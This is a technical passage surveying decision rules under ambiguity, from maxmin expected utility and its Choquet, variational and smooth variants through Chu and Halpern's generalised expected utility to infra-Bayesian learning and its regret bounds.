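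The proof starts with constant acts. Certainty independence is the same as full independence for these acts, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the utility function u. Monotonicity and continuity imply that every act f is exactly as good as some constant act. Let a be the list of utilities that f yields in the different states, and let I(a) be the utility of the equally good constant act.

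The axioms restrict the function I in four ways. Monotonicity implies that raising the utility in any state never lowers I. Certainty independence implies that adding 1 to the utility in every state adds 1 to I, and that doubling every utility doubles I. Uncertainty aversion implies that I(a + b) is at least I(a) + I(b) for any two lists of utilities a and b, since one list may be high in states where the other is low.

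A function with these properties curves like a dome. At any point b, there is a flat plane that touches the dome and never passes below it. The plane's slopes, one for each state, are never negative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. Under this distribution, the expected utility of b is exactly I(b), and the expected utility of any other list is at least its value of I. Let C be the smallest closed convex set that contains the distributions found this way for all lists. Under every distribution in C, the expected utility of a list a is at least I(a), and under at least one it is exactly I(a). So I(a) is the minimum expected utility of a over C. *Simple Proofs of the Variational and Multiple Priors Representations* (Ball, 2023) gives a shorter proof that relies mainly on the Hahn–Banach theorem, a general result about such separating planes.

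Another separating plane shows that the set is unique. If a different set represented the same preferences, one of the two would contain a distribution outside the other. A plane separating that distribution from the other set would define an act whose minimum expected utility is lower on the set containing the distribution. But the act's minimum on each set must equal the utility of the constant act that is equally good, so the two sets cannot differ.

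An observer can therefore work out an agent's credal set from its choices. In the two-colour urn, an agent that values a ticket on black and a ticket on yellow each as much as a known 1/4 chance of winning must have a credal set in which the chance of black runs from 1/4 to 3/4. With more than two states, bets on single events may not be enough. Suppose an agent thinks that states 1 and 3 are equally likely, and that the chance of state 2 is anywhere from 0 to 1/2. An act with utilities 2, 1 and 0 in states 1, 2 and 3 is worth 1 under every distribution in this set. The act is worth only 3/4 under the distribution with chances 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so that distribution lies outside the set, yet it makes every event at least as likely as that event's lowest chance in the set. To rule it out, the observer needs to see how the agent values acts with three different payoffs.

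Adding full independence to the axioms shrinks C to one member. Hedging between equally good acts then gains the agent nothing, so I(a + b) equals I(a) + I(b), and I is a weighted sum of the utilities in the different states. Within this family, expected utility maximisers are therefore the agents for whom hedging never has any value. If C has more than one member, its members disagree about the chance of some event. The lowest chances they give to that event and to its complement then add up to less than 1, although bets on both would together pay 1 for certain.

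### A wider family of rules

Certainty independence is one way of making room for hedging. David Schmeidler had earlier restricted independence to acts that rank the states in the same order from worst to best. Such acts do well and badly together, so mixing them hedges nothing. His axioms lead to Choquet expected utility, which replaces the probability distribution with a capacity v. A capacity gives the impossible event 0, the certain event 1, and a larger event at least as much as any smaller event inside it, but the values of separate events need not add up. If an act's utilities, from worst to best, are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, its score is

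u₁ + Σ v(the act yields at least uᵢ) · (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 2 to n.

The agent starts with the act's lowest utility and adds each increase to the next-highest utility, weighted by the capacity of the event in which the act yields at least that higher utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accounts for the Ellsberg choices with a capacity of 1/3 for red, 1/9 each for black and yellow, and 4/9 for red-or-yellow. With these capacities, an act worth 6 on red, 3 on yellow and 0 on black has a value of 3 × 4/9 + 3 × 1/3 = 7/3. If all three colours were equally likely, its expected utility would be 3.

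Choquet expected utility overlaps with the maxmin rule, but neither contains the other. If v is convex, meaning that v(E or F) + v(E and F) is never less than v(E) + v(F), the score equals the minimum expected utility over all distributions that give every event at least its capacity. In the example, this minimum is again 7/3 and occurs when yellow has a chance of 1/9. Some maxmin agents fall outside the Choquet family, such as the agent that valued the act with utilities 2, 1 and 0 at exactly 1. A capacity built from that agent's lowest chance for each event gives that act only 3/4. Conversely, a non-convex capacity can describe an agent that likes ambiguity. When the credal set contains every distribution, the Hurwicz rule is Choquet expected utility with a capacity of 1 − α for every event that is neither impossible nor certain.

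The maxmin formula also treats every distribution as either fully in the set or fully out of it. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, give each distribution a penalty c(p) instead. A variational agent scores an act by

the minimum, over all distributions p, of E_p[u(f)] + c(p).

The penalty is never negative, and it is 0 for at least one distribution. The higher a distribution's penalty, the less that distribution can lower an act's score. An important case is the multiplier rule of Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, designed for decision makers who have a model but do not fully trust it. Strzalecki (2008), which derives the rule from axioms, gives its penalty as θ times the relative entropy of p with respect to a reference distribution q. Relative entropy measures how far p departs from q,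 and it is 0 only when the two are the same. A higher θ means more trust in q, and an infinite θ gives expected utility under q.

The variational axioms weaken certainty independence further. Adding the same utility in every state still does not change the ranking of acts, but multiplying all utilities by the same positive number may. Suppose that, in an urn of black and yellow balls, an agent's penalty for a chance b of black is 4(b − 1/2)². If the prize has utility 1, the agent scores a ticket on black at 0.4375 and prefers it to a ticket with a known 40% chance of winning, which scores 0.4. If the prize has utility 4, the ticket on black scores 1 and the ticket with the known chance scores 1.6, so the preference reverses. A maxmin agent's preference cannot reverse in this way, because its score for each ticket rises in proportion to the prize's utility.

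Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, defends a form of sensitivity to stakes, though such sensitivity may look like an inconsistency. In his example, a doctor thinks each of two patients has a 2/3 chance of having a disease that calls for invasive treatment. All the tests support this estimate for one patient, while the evidence for the other is contradictory. Expected utility theory recommends the same treatment for both, but Hill thinks the doctor could reasonably be more cautious with the second. He represents beliefs by a nested family of credal sets, with larger sets for judgements held more confidently, and the agent uses a larger set when more is at stake. The maxmin version of his rule maximises minimum expected utility over the set that suits the stakes.

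Xue (2013) lets caution depend on how well off the agent already is. The penalty becomes c(E_p[u(f)], p), which never falls as expected utility rises, so an agent with more guaranteed utility evaluates its acts by more favourable distributions. If the penalty does not depend on expected utility, this is the variational rule.

Smooth ambiguity preferences, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, use an average where the rules above take a minimum. The agent has a second-order probability μ over the distributions that might be correct, and scores an act by

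Σ μ(p) · φ(E_p[u(f)]), summed over all those distributions.

Here φ is an increasing function. If its graph bends downwards, a shortfall in expected utility under one distribution lowers the overall value by more than an equally large gain under another raises it. Suppose the chance of black is either 1/4 or 3/4, with μ giving 1/2 to each. If φ is the square root, a ticket on black is worth as much as a known chance of about 47%. If φ(x) = −1/x¹⁰, which bends much more sharply, the ticket is worth about 27%, close to the 25% of a maxmin agent that considers the same two distributions.

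Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty averse preferences*, cover most of these agents at once. They study preferences that are complete, transitive and monotone and that satisfy uncertainty aversion, with independence required only among constant acts. Apart from technical conditions, such an agent scores an act by

the minimum, over all distributions p, of G(E_p[u(f)], p),

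where G never decreases as expected utility rises and satisfies a convexity condition. The variational rule is the case in which G adds a penalty to expected utility. Smooth preferences belong to the class if φ bends downwards, and Choquet preferences belong if the capacity is convex. A Hurwicz agent with α = 0.4 does not. In the urn where the chance of black runs from 1/4 to 3/4, it scores a ticket on either colour at 0.55 and the even mixture of the two at only 0.5, so it would rather not hedge.

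| Rule | Expected utility is the case where | Maxmin expected utility is the case where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choquet | The capacities of separate events add up | The capacity is convex (this yields only some credal sets) |
| Variational | c is 0 for one distribution and infinite for all others | c is 0 throughout the credal set and infinite outside it |
| Smooth | φ is a straight line | φ bends without limit (maxmin is approached but not reached) |
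| Uncertainty averse | G equals expected utility for one distribution and is infinite for all others | G equals expected utility throughout the credal set and is infinite outside it |

### Objective and subjective rationality

Hill points out that the unanimity rule keeps the sure-thing principle but leaves some pairs of options unranked, while the maxmin rule gives up the principle to rank every pair. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) combines the two rules by giving one agent two preference relations.

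They call a choice objectively rational if the agent can convince any reasonable person that it is right, given the agent's utilities, and subjectively rational if nobody can convince the agent that it is wrong. They compare objective rationality to criminal law, where a court convicts only if guilt is beyond reasonable doubt, and subjective rationality to civil law, where a court has to decide between two parties even when the evidence is thin.

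The objective relation satisfies full independence but need not rank every pair of acts. Under the remaining basic conditions, it follows the unanimity rule for some credal set, so f is objectively at least as good as g exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. The subjective relation ranks every pair but satisfies only certainty independence, because a subjective preference may rest on nothing more than a lack of information. In the two-colour urn, for example, the agent may treat tickets on black and yellow as equally good only because it has no reason to favour either. If a consultant argues that the two must then remain equally good when each is mixed with a ticket on black, the agent can reply that it was indifferent only by default, for lack of information, and that such indifference is too weak to support further conclusions.

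Two more axioms connect the relations. Consistency requires that if f is objectively at least as good as g, it is also subjectively at least as good. Caution requires that if g is not objectively at least as good as a constant act, then the constant act is subjectively at least as good as g. Together with the other axioms, these two imply that a single credal set represents both relations, the objective one by unanimity and the subjective one by the maxmin rule.

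The minimum comes from comparing an act g with a constant act of utility x. If x is no higher than g's lowest expected utility, g's expected utility is at least x under every distribution in the set, so consistency requires the agent to find g at least as good as the constant act. If x is higher, g's expected utility is below x under at least one distribution, so caution requires the agent to find the constant act at least as good as g. The constant act that is as good as g must therefore have a utility equal to g's lowest expected utility. The proof doesn't assume uncertainty aversion, because caution already implies it.

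Gilboa and colleagues call the caution axiom "quite extreme". Suppose an act has utility 1 in every state but one, where it has utility −0.01, and the agent's credal set contains every distribution. Under caution, the agent must take a certain 0 instead. Gilboa and colleagues present caution as one example of how to complete the objective relation, and regard only consistency as fundamental. Without caution but with the other maxmin axioms, the agent may apply the maxmin rule to a subset of the distributions that represent its objective preferences. If that subset contains only one distribution, the agent maximises expected utility. An expected utility maximiser and a maxmin agent can thus have the same objective preferences and differ only in how they choose when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. *Objective rationality and uncertainty averse preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, 2016) extends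 this link from the unanimity rule to a much wider class of uncertainty-averse agents, which need not treat all the distributions in the set as equally plausible.

An observer who sees only the subjective choices can recover the objective ones. Under the theorem's assumptions, f is objectively at least as good as g exactly when the agent finds f mixed with a third act at least as good as g mixed with the same act in the same proportion, for every third act and every proportion. This test doesn't depend on the maxmin rule. *A more robust definition of multiple priors* (Ghirardato and Siniscalchi, 2010) derives a credal set for agents that satisfy neither certainty independence nor uncertainty aversion, as long as their preferences are monotone, suitably continuous and well behaved among constant acts. A credal set can therefore describe what an agent treats as uncertain without specifying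 how cautious the agent is.

The definition of subjective rationality comes from a test that Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 2001. Behaviour is irrational for an agent who, after seeing it analysed, feels embarrassed or wants to change it. People whose choices change when a problem is reworded often want to revise them once they notice this. Chess players who miss the best move usually are not embarrassed, and criticising them would not help them find it. On this test, a theorist should keep a norm only if explaining it can change what people do.

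Both kinds of agent can pass the test. One person who understands the hedging argument may stand by the Ellsberg choices, while another may conclude from it that full independence should govern all preferences. The first is then rational as a maxmin agent, and the second would be irrational to remain one. A drawback is that rationality depends on the person being tested. Someone who cannot follow the analysis will not be embarrassed by it, and so counts as rational more easily than a cleverer person who makes the same choice. Gilboa and colleagues accept this because they want to use the word "rational" to work out which advice is useful, not to award a "medal of honor". The test does not suit anyone who thinks a choice can be wrong even if the agent will never admit it.

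### What the axioms leave open

A policymaker who accepts all of Savage's axioms should have a probability that the Earth will warm by at least 2 degrees over the next five years, but, as Gilboa and colleagues observe, the axioms do not determine what it should be. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms likewise require her to act as if she had a credal set, without determining which one. In an urn with unknown numbers of black and yellow balls, an agent that obeys them may value a ticket on black, with a prize of utility 1, at anything from 0 to 1. The values of this ticket and a matching ticket on yellow must add up to at most 1. Under expected utility they must add up to exactly 1, but either value alone can still be anything from 0 to 1. The objection that the axioms do not determine what an agent should believe therefore applies to both theories, though the wider one also leaves the agent's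 degree of caution open.

The maxmin formula makes this extra freedom harder to manage because it does not separate caution from belief. One agent is more averse to uncertainty than another if, whenever it accepts an act in place of a sure amount, the other does too. Hill reports a theorem that, for two maxmin agents with the same utility function, the first is more averse than the second exactly when its credal set contains the second's. In climate policy, scientists are supposed to supply the facts and governments the values. If the scientists report the credal sets that represent their own choices, they also pass on their own tolerance of uncertainty. Smooth preferences offer a way to separate the two, with μ representing belief and φ representing caution. Hill objects that φ must then account for the effect of weak evidence, which ought to be part of the agent's beliefs. He claims that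 his own rule separates them better, with the nested sets representing belief and the choice of set for given stakes representing caution.

One reply to the objection is to use the axioms as rules of inference. An adviser can remind the policymaker that she has already chosen f over g and g over h, and conclude that she should choose f over h, without asking her to endorse transitivity in general. Gilboa and colleagues prefer this reading because it lets the policymaker derive new preferences from those she already has. This method may never rank every pair of policies, and it needs some preferences to start from.

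Another approach starts from evidence. Gilboa and colleagues cite work by Thibault Gajdos, Takashi Hayashi, Jean-Marc Tallon and Jean-Christophe Vergnaud, who take as given a set of distributions that the available information allows. The agent then applies the maxmin rule to some part of that set. This ties the credal set to the information but doesn't determine how much of the original set the agent should use. Two agents with the same information about an urn could still value a ticket on black differently without violating the axioms.

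## A general formula that can represent almost every decision rule

Economists who weaken axioms get families of rules, each with its own formula. The computer scientists Chu and Halpern (2003) started instead from the formula for expected utility in *Great Expectations. Part I*. They kept its structure, in which an agent weights each utility by how likely it is and combines the results, but let almost everything within that structure vary. Their generalised expected utility includes expected utility and maxmin expected utility as special cases, along with nearly every other rule in the literature.

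### Plausibility measures and expectation domains

A plausibility measure, which Nir Friedman and Halpern introduced in 1995, gives each event a plausibility that need not be a number. Some pairs of plausibilities may have no ranking, whereas any two probabilities can be compared. The impossible event gets the lowest plausibility, ⊥, and the certain event gets the highest, ⊤. An event is always at least as plausible as any event it contains. Probabilities and capacities meet this definition, and so do labels such as "unlikely" and "very likely". Utilities can also be labels, such as "bad" and "good", and their ranking need not be transitive.

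A plausibility such as "likely" and a utility such as "good" can't be multiplied like numbers, so the agent needs another way to combine them. An expectation domain provides one. It consists of a set P of plausibilities, a set U of utilities, a set V of values with a relation ≽ that compares them, and two operations. Like multiplication, ⊗ combines a plausibility and a utility into a value. Like addition, ⊕ combines two values into one, and the order and grouping of the values must not affect the result. Every utility must also be a value, and two utilities must compare in V as they do in U. If a utility x is certain, its value must be x, so ⊤ ⊗ x = x.

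If Pl is the plausibility measure, the generalised expected utility of an act f is

GEU(f) = ⊕ [Pl(f yields utility x) ⊗ x], combined over all the utilities x that f can yield.

The agent finds f at least as good as g exactly when GEU(f) ≽ GEU(g). Chu and Halpern consider only acts with finitely many outcomes, so there are only finitely many values to combine. The table shows the choices that produce three familiar rules.

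| Ingredient | Expected utility | Utility in the worst state | Maxmin expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plausibility of an event | Its probability | 1 if the event contains any state, otherwise 0 | A list of its probabilities, one for each distribution in the credal set |
| Plausibility ⊗ utility x | Their product | x if the plausibility is 1, infinity if it is 0 | The list with every entry multiplied by x |
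| ⊕ | Sum | The smaller value | Sum, entry by entry |
| Better value | The higher number | The higher number | The list with the higher minimum |

Savage's state-by-state version of minimax regret also fits the formula, but less naturally. Let m be the highest utility any available act yields in any state, and let m(E) be the highest utility any available act yields in any state in E. The event E gets plausibility e^(m(E) − m), ⊗ subtracts the natural logarithm of the plausibility from the utility, and ⊕ takes the smaller value. The result is m minus the act's largest regret.

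A plausibility in this formula need not describe a belief, because it can depend on which bets are available. In the three-colour urn, if the agent can bet only on red or black and the prize has utility 1, yellow has a plausibility of about 0.37, because neither bet pays on yellow. Adding a bet on black-or-yellow raises yellow's plausibility to 1, though the urn has not changed.

### The Ellsberg bets

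Suppose the maxmin agent's credal set lets the chance of black, b, run from 0 to 2/3. An event's plausibility then consists of its probabilities for every b in that range. An act's lowest expected utility always occurs at one end of the range, so the probabilities at b = 0 and b = 2/3 are enough to compare bets. Red has plausibility (1/3, 1/3), black has (0, 2/3) and yellow has (2/3, 0). Red is more probable than black at b = 0 but less probable at b = 2/3, so neither event is more plausible than the other.

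A bet on red yields utility 1 with plausibility (1/3, 1/3) and utility 0 with plausibility (2/3, 2/3). Multiplying each utility by its plausibility gives (1/3, 1/3) and (0, 0), which add up to (1/3, 1/3). The other bets work the same way.

| Bet | Value | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | (1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 |
| Black | (0, 2/3) | 0 |
| Red or yellow | (1, 1/3) | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | (2/3, 2/3) | 2/3 |

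Ranking the pairs by their minimum gives the usual Ellsberg preferences.

The agent's caution enters only in this last step. Chu and Halpern illustrate this with an agent that is unsure which of two distributions is right, so each list is a pair. If one pair ranks at least as high as another only when both its entries are at least as high, the same values produce the unanimity rule. Ranking the pairs by a weighted average of their lower and higher entries would produce the Hurwicz rule. If the credal set has only one member, each list has a single entry and all these rankings reduce to expected utility. A maxmin agent therefore does the same arithmetic as an expected utility maximiser, but does it for several distributions and then needs a way to compare the lists.

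### Representing an agent and representing a rule

The broadest result is that generalised expected utility can represent every preference relation a single agent might have on acts, even one that is incomplete, intransitive or otherwise unreasonable. In the proof, each outcome is its own utility and each event is its own plausibility. The operation ⊗ pairs an event with an outcome, and ⊕ gathers the pairs into one set. For the cook with the doubtful egg, the value of cracking it is "large omelette if fresh, ruined omelette if rotten", which is the act itself. The values are then ranked exactly as the cook ranks the acts. The same construction represents the diner whose pizza preferences form a cycle.

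The formula can represent only agents that treat acts alike when they have the same outcome in every state. In Chu and Halpern's example, Alice owns a red umbrella and a blue one. If the only outcomes are "getting wet" and "staying dry", no version of the formula can represent a preference for carrying the red one, because the outcomes would have to include the umbrella's colour.

A stronger version of the theorem fixes the expectation domain and the plausibility measure in advance for a given set of acts, so that only the utility function varies from one agent to another. In the proof, the utility of each outcome includes a complete copy of the agent's preference relation, and the utilities can reproduce the agent's choices only because of this copy.

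Representing a decision rule is harder than representing one agent's preferences, because the representation must work for every agent that might use the rule. A rule takes an agent's tastes, and usually its beliefs, and returns a ranking of acts. *Great Expectations. Part II* (Chu and Halpern, 2004) defines a representation as a translation that covers every decision problem to which the rule applies. The translation leaves the acts, utilities and plausibilities unchanged and supplies only ⊗, ⊕ and the ranking of values. The formula must then rank the acts as the rule does. The maxmin encoding meets this definition because the same method works for any credal set and any real-valued utility function.

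A rule has a representation in this strict sense if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It respects utility. If two acts each yield the same utility in every state, the rule ranks them by those utilities.
- It is uniform. If two acts yield each utility with the same plausibility, the rule treats them alike. (For a rule that doesn't use beliefs, this applies to acts that yield the same utility in every state.)

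Choquet expected utility, which replaces probabilities with capacities that need not add up, is not uniform. Chu and Halpern show this with three states and two acts. The first act yields utilities 1, 2 and 3 in states 1, 2 and 3, and the second yields 3, 2 and 1. Any event that includes both state 1 and state 2 has capacity 1, and every other event has capacity 0. Each act therefore yields each utility with capacity 0, so the generalised formula gives the two acts the same value. Choquet expected utility gives them different values because it uses the capacity of getting *at least* 2. The first act yields at least 2 in states 2 and 3, which together have capacity 0, so it scores 1. The second does so in states 1 and 2, which together have capacity 1, so it scores 2.

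The claim that the formula can represent almost every decision rule relies on a looser kind of representation, which Chu and Halpern call ordinal. An ordinal representation may replace the utilities and plausibilities with others, as long as outcomes and events keep their order. A rule has an ordinal representation if and only if it weakly respects utility, meaning that it ranks constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state, by the utilities of their outcomes. This condition is easy to meet. A rule would fail it only by doing something like ranking a small omelette for certain above a large one for certain when the large one has more utility.

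The proof labels each plausibility with its event and each utility with its outcome. These labels don't change how anything is ordered, though the theorem must allow two different plausibilities to tie. With the labels, the value of an act again lists what the act yields in each state, which restores the information that Choquet expected utility requires.

### The 2024 extension

Fargier and Pomeret-Coquot (2024), in *Generalized Expected Utility as a Universal Decision Rule*, extend the formula to represent several rules that, by their account, earlier work could not capture. The main one is the Choquet integral, the calculation behind Choquet expected utility. This is compatible with the claim that the older formula represents almost every rule, because the two claims use different senses of "represent". Chu and Halpern proved that Choquet expected utility has no strict representation.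 Their near-universal result concerns ordinal representation, which covers Choquet expected utility by altering the agent's plausibilities.

They had also noticed that the problem can be avoided where Choquet expected utility coincides with the maxmin rule, as it does for convex capacities, by using the maxmin encoding instead. In the three-state example, the credal set contains every distribution that assigns probability zero to state 3, and the lowest expected utilities are again 1 and 2. But changing the encoding changes the agent's beliefs, because a capacity ranks every pair of events, while a credal set leaves some pairs unranked.

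The extension builds expected utility from mass functions instead. In the ordinary numerical case, a mass function distributes the number 1 over events, and the capacity of an event is the total mass of all the events inside it. (Some masses may be negative.) Each determines the other, so moving from a capacity to its mass function loses nothing. The Choquet score of an act is

Σ m(E) · (the lowest utility the act yields in E), summed over all events E,

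where m(E) is the mass of E. In the three-state example, the event made up of states 1 and 2 has all the mass. The lowest utility there is 1 for the first act and 2 for the second, as before. The original formula failed because it looked up the plausibility of each utility separately, and in this example the separate plausibilities do not determine the plausibility of a combined event. A mass function keeps that information. Fargier and Pomeret-Coquot define an algebraic version of it for plausibilities that need not be numbers, and prove that a rule needs to satisfy only "a very weak condition" to have a representation of their kind.

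### Savage's postulates as constraints

A formula that can represent every agent gives no grounds for criticising any of them. Chu and Halpern anticipate the complaint that their formula is too general to guide choice, and call its generality "a feature, not a bug". They planned to start with a framework that excludes no agent and add constraints one at a time, rather than propose another decision rule. They show how this works for Savage's first six postulates.

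| Savage's postulate | Matching constraint on the formula |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Preferences are complete and transitive | The ranking of the values that acts attain is complete and transitive |
| 2. States in which two acts agree don't affect the preference between them | Replacing a part that two values share with another shared part doesn't change their ranking |
| 3. Outcomes keep their ranking on any event that matters to the agent | Weighting two utilities by the plausibility of such an event, and adding the same remainder to both, keeps their ranking |
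| 4. Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prizes | The values of bets on the two events keep their ranking when the prizes change |
| 5. Some outcome is better than another | Some utility is higher than another |
| 6. If one act is better than another, the states divide into parts so small that changing either act on one part leaves it better | If one value is higher than another, they divide into parts so small that changing either value in one part leaves it higher |

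According to the theorem, an agent satisfies any selection of the postulates exactly when the formula satisfies the matching constraints. For some postulates, this holds only if the agent has preferences over a rich enough set of acts and splitting an event in two does not change the value of an outcome that occurs on it.

The second constraint is the sure-thing principle, which the Ellsberg preferences violate. Between the first pair of bets and the second, yellow's contribution to each value changes from (0, 0) to (2/3, 0). This turns (1/3, 1/3) into (1, 1/3) and (0, 2/3) into (2/3, 2/3), which reverses the order of their minimums. Such a change never affects the unanimity ranking, because adding the same pair to both sides doesn't change which is higher in a given position, but that ranking fails the first constraint. Any argument for giving up one constraint rather than the other has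 to come from outside the framework.

Tighter constraints on the general formula can also give other rules some of expected utility's useful properties. *Axiomatic Foundations for a Class of Generalized Expected Utility* (2012) gives two sets of axioms for a narrower class, algebraic expected utility. This class takes its operations from a semiring, a structure whose versions of addition and multiplication obey many of the usual laws but may not allow subtraction. All the rules in the class are linear and dynamically consistent, so an agent can use them to plan a sequence of decisions. The general formula guarantees neither property without the added axioms.

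### Uses and limits of a universal formula

Chu and Halpern argue that the universal result is useful for comparing rules and designing new ones. Translating one rule into another resembles a reduction in the theory of computation, where a method for solving one problem can be used to solve another. Rules could therefore form a hierarchy based on which other rules they can represent. The framework also extends to preferences over lotteries and covers rules such as cumulative prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of how people weigh gains and losses.

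The main practical example is software that makes decisions for people. A set of probability distributions may represent the program's information better than a single distribution, and its user may describe outcomes as "terrific" or "terrible" instead of giving numbers. A designer can choose plausibilities and utilities to match, then look for operations and a ranking that satisfy the postulates the program should obey.

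A representation is more useful the more briefly its parts can be described, as Chu and Halpern acknowledge. The maxmin encoding is short, and someone who has worked out an agent's credal set and utilities can use it to predict how the agent will choose between bets it has never seen. The construction that represents every agent can't be used this way, because its ranking of values only relabels the agent's ranking of acts. To fill in the part of the ranking that covers two acts, an observer must already know how the agent would choose between them.

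Generality also makes it harder to infer beliefs from choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms let an observer recover a unique credal set. But once the expectation domain may vary, even an agent that obeys all of Savage's postulates, and so has a unique probability distribution under the standard formula, has other representations. Knowing that an agent maximises generalised expected utility is therefore not enough to tell what it believes.

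The formula doesn't settle Newcomb's problem either. Even if the contents of box B count as a state independent of the choice, the formula can represent both agents that take only box B and agents that take both boxes.

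## Infra-Bayesianism: a theory of learning with expected utility as a special case

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in a series of online posts in 2020 to address the problem of learning in a world too complicated to describe fully. A formula that can represent every agent doesn't help an agent form or revise beliefs. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses use sets of probability distributions, so an agent can learn that part of its environment follows a pattern without assigning probabilities to everything else. Bayesian expected utility maximisation is the special case in which every set contains only one distribution.

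### Why a learner cannot rely on realizability

A Bayesian learner has a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything the learner might observe, and a prior that gives each hypothesis a weight. An observation raises the weight of the hypotheses that made it likely and lowers the weight of the rest. The strongest guarantees that such a learner will end up choosing well assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

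A guessing game shows what can go wrong otherwise. Each round, an agent guesses heads or tails and wins a dollar if its guess matches what a machine displays. The machine runs a copy of the agent's program and displays the opposite of its guess. The agent believes the results come from a coin, and it gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. It guesses heads and sees tails, then guesses tails and sees heads, which returns it to equal weights. It loses every round, even though it always expects to win at least half the time.

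The agent can't just add the machine to its list. To predict the machine, the agent would have to run its own program, which would consult the hypothesis about the machine, which would run the program again, without end. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe a related difficulty called the grain of truth problem. Two players each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. If a strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class falls outside it, as can happen, at least one player faces an opponent their hypotheses don't include. Despite recent progress with reflective oracles (idealised devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the device), nobody has found a general and natural class that contains the strategies that learn to do well against it.

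Even an environment that contains no copy of the agent can be too complex for the agent to model exactly. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any family of models that includes an exact description of physical law would be intractably large, because the physical world is far more computationally complex than an agent inside it. The world's size alone doesn't prove this, since a short program can generate a large world, but an agent that had the right program still could not run it fast enough to act on its predictions.

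One alternative is to assume nothing about the environment and compare the learner with the best of a given list of strategies. Researchers have studied this approach for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. Kosoy and Pathak object that regret then grows with the square root of the number of strategies, which is hopeless for long lists, and that impossibility results are easy to prove for infinite ones. Infra-Bayesianism keeps hypotheses about the environment but lets each describe only part of it. It still assumes one of the hypotheses is true, but a partial description is easier to get right than a complete one.

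### Hypotheses, priors and choice

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a law that assigns each policy a credal set, which contains every probability distribution over histories that the hypothesis allows if the agent follows that policy. Suppose the machine in the guessing game displays heads on every tenth round, whatever the agent guesses. A hypothesis can include this pattern and allow any distribution over outcomes in the other rounds. An agent that learnt the pattern would win a tenth of the rounds, even if the machine kept displaying the opposite of its guess in the rest.

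The agent also has a prior over hypotheses. If w(h) is the weight of hypothesis h, and h(π) is the credal set that h assigns to policy π, the score of π is

Σ w(h) · (the minimum, over all p in h(π), of E_p[u]), summed over all hypotheses h,

and the agent follows the policy with the highest score. If each credal set has one member, this is Bayesian expected utility maximisation. If there is only one hypothesis, it is Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule applied to policies.

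The agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, then averages the results using the hypotheses' weights. For example, suppose an agent has two hypotheses about the chance of drawing a black ball from an urn of black and yellow balls. Under the first, which has weight 0.9, the chance is between 0.6 and 0.8. Under the second, which has weight 0.1, it is between 0 and 0.2. The agent can choose either a certain utility of 0.4 or a ticket that gives utility 1 if the ball is black and 0 otherwise. The ticket scores 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54, so the agent takes it. An agent that put both ranges into one credal set and used the minimum expected utility over that set would score the ticket at 0 and take the 0.4.

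The agent is not an expected utility maximiser either. A ticket on yellow scores 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and the two tickets' scores add up to only 0.80, although one of the tickets must win. The agent averages over the uncertainty for which it has weights and assumes the worst case for the rest.

In a single choice like this one, the theory adds nothing to what Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms already allow. Averaging one distribution from each hypothesis, in proportion to the weights, produces a credal set in which the chance of black runs from 0.54 to 0.74, and the ordinary maxmin rule applied to that set gives the same scores. The separate hypotheses matter once the agent acts repeatedly, because it can then find out which of them are true. (The rule for updating them must also keep account of the branches of the future that an observation has ruled out.)

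### Regret against what a true hypothesis guarantees

Learning theory judges an agent by how well it does in the long run under each hypothesis, without relying on the prior. Suppose the agent acts for T rounds, and a hypothesis h assigns to each action a credal set of distributions over outcomes. An action can be a single move or a complete policy for an episode of many moves. Let v_h(a) be the lowest expected reward of action a over its credal set, and let V_h be the maximum of v_h(a) over all actions. An agent that knew h and nothing else could guarantee an expected reward of V_h per round.

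A hypothesis is true if, on every round, the environment draws the outcome from a distribution in the credal set for the action taken. The environment may change over time and respond to everything the agent has done so far, provided it stays within those sets. Several hypotheses can be true at once, since one may describe more than another. The agent's regret for h is

T · V_h − (the agent's expected total reward),

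in whichever environment makes this largest among those for which h is true. Appel and Kosoy call a class of hypotheses learnable if some algorithm keeps the regret for all of them within a constant multiple of T^p, for some p below 1. The average shortfall per round then shrinks towards zero.

This benchmark is lower than the usual one for changing environments, which is the reward of the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. Measuring regret against the guaranteed value avoids this result.

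Suppose an algorithm keeps regret below B for every hypothesis in a finite class. The policy with the highest score under the prior maximises the weighted sum of guaranteed rewards, so its weighted average regret is no higher than the algorithm's. None of its regrets is negative, because an environment can always give the agent the worst case of whatever action it picks. The policy's regret for a hypothesis with weight w is therefore at most B/w. If the true hypothesis has weight 0.01, the bound is 100B, but the average shortfall still disappears if B grows more slowly than T.

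### What is learnable

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proved regret bounds for bandits whose arms have credal sets. On each round, the agent picks an arm, and an adversary picks a distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis assigns to that arm. The agent then sees an outcome and can calculate its reward from it. Kosoy treats the adversary mainly as a metaphor for features of the world that are hard to model.

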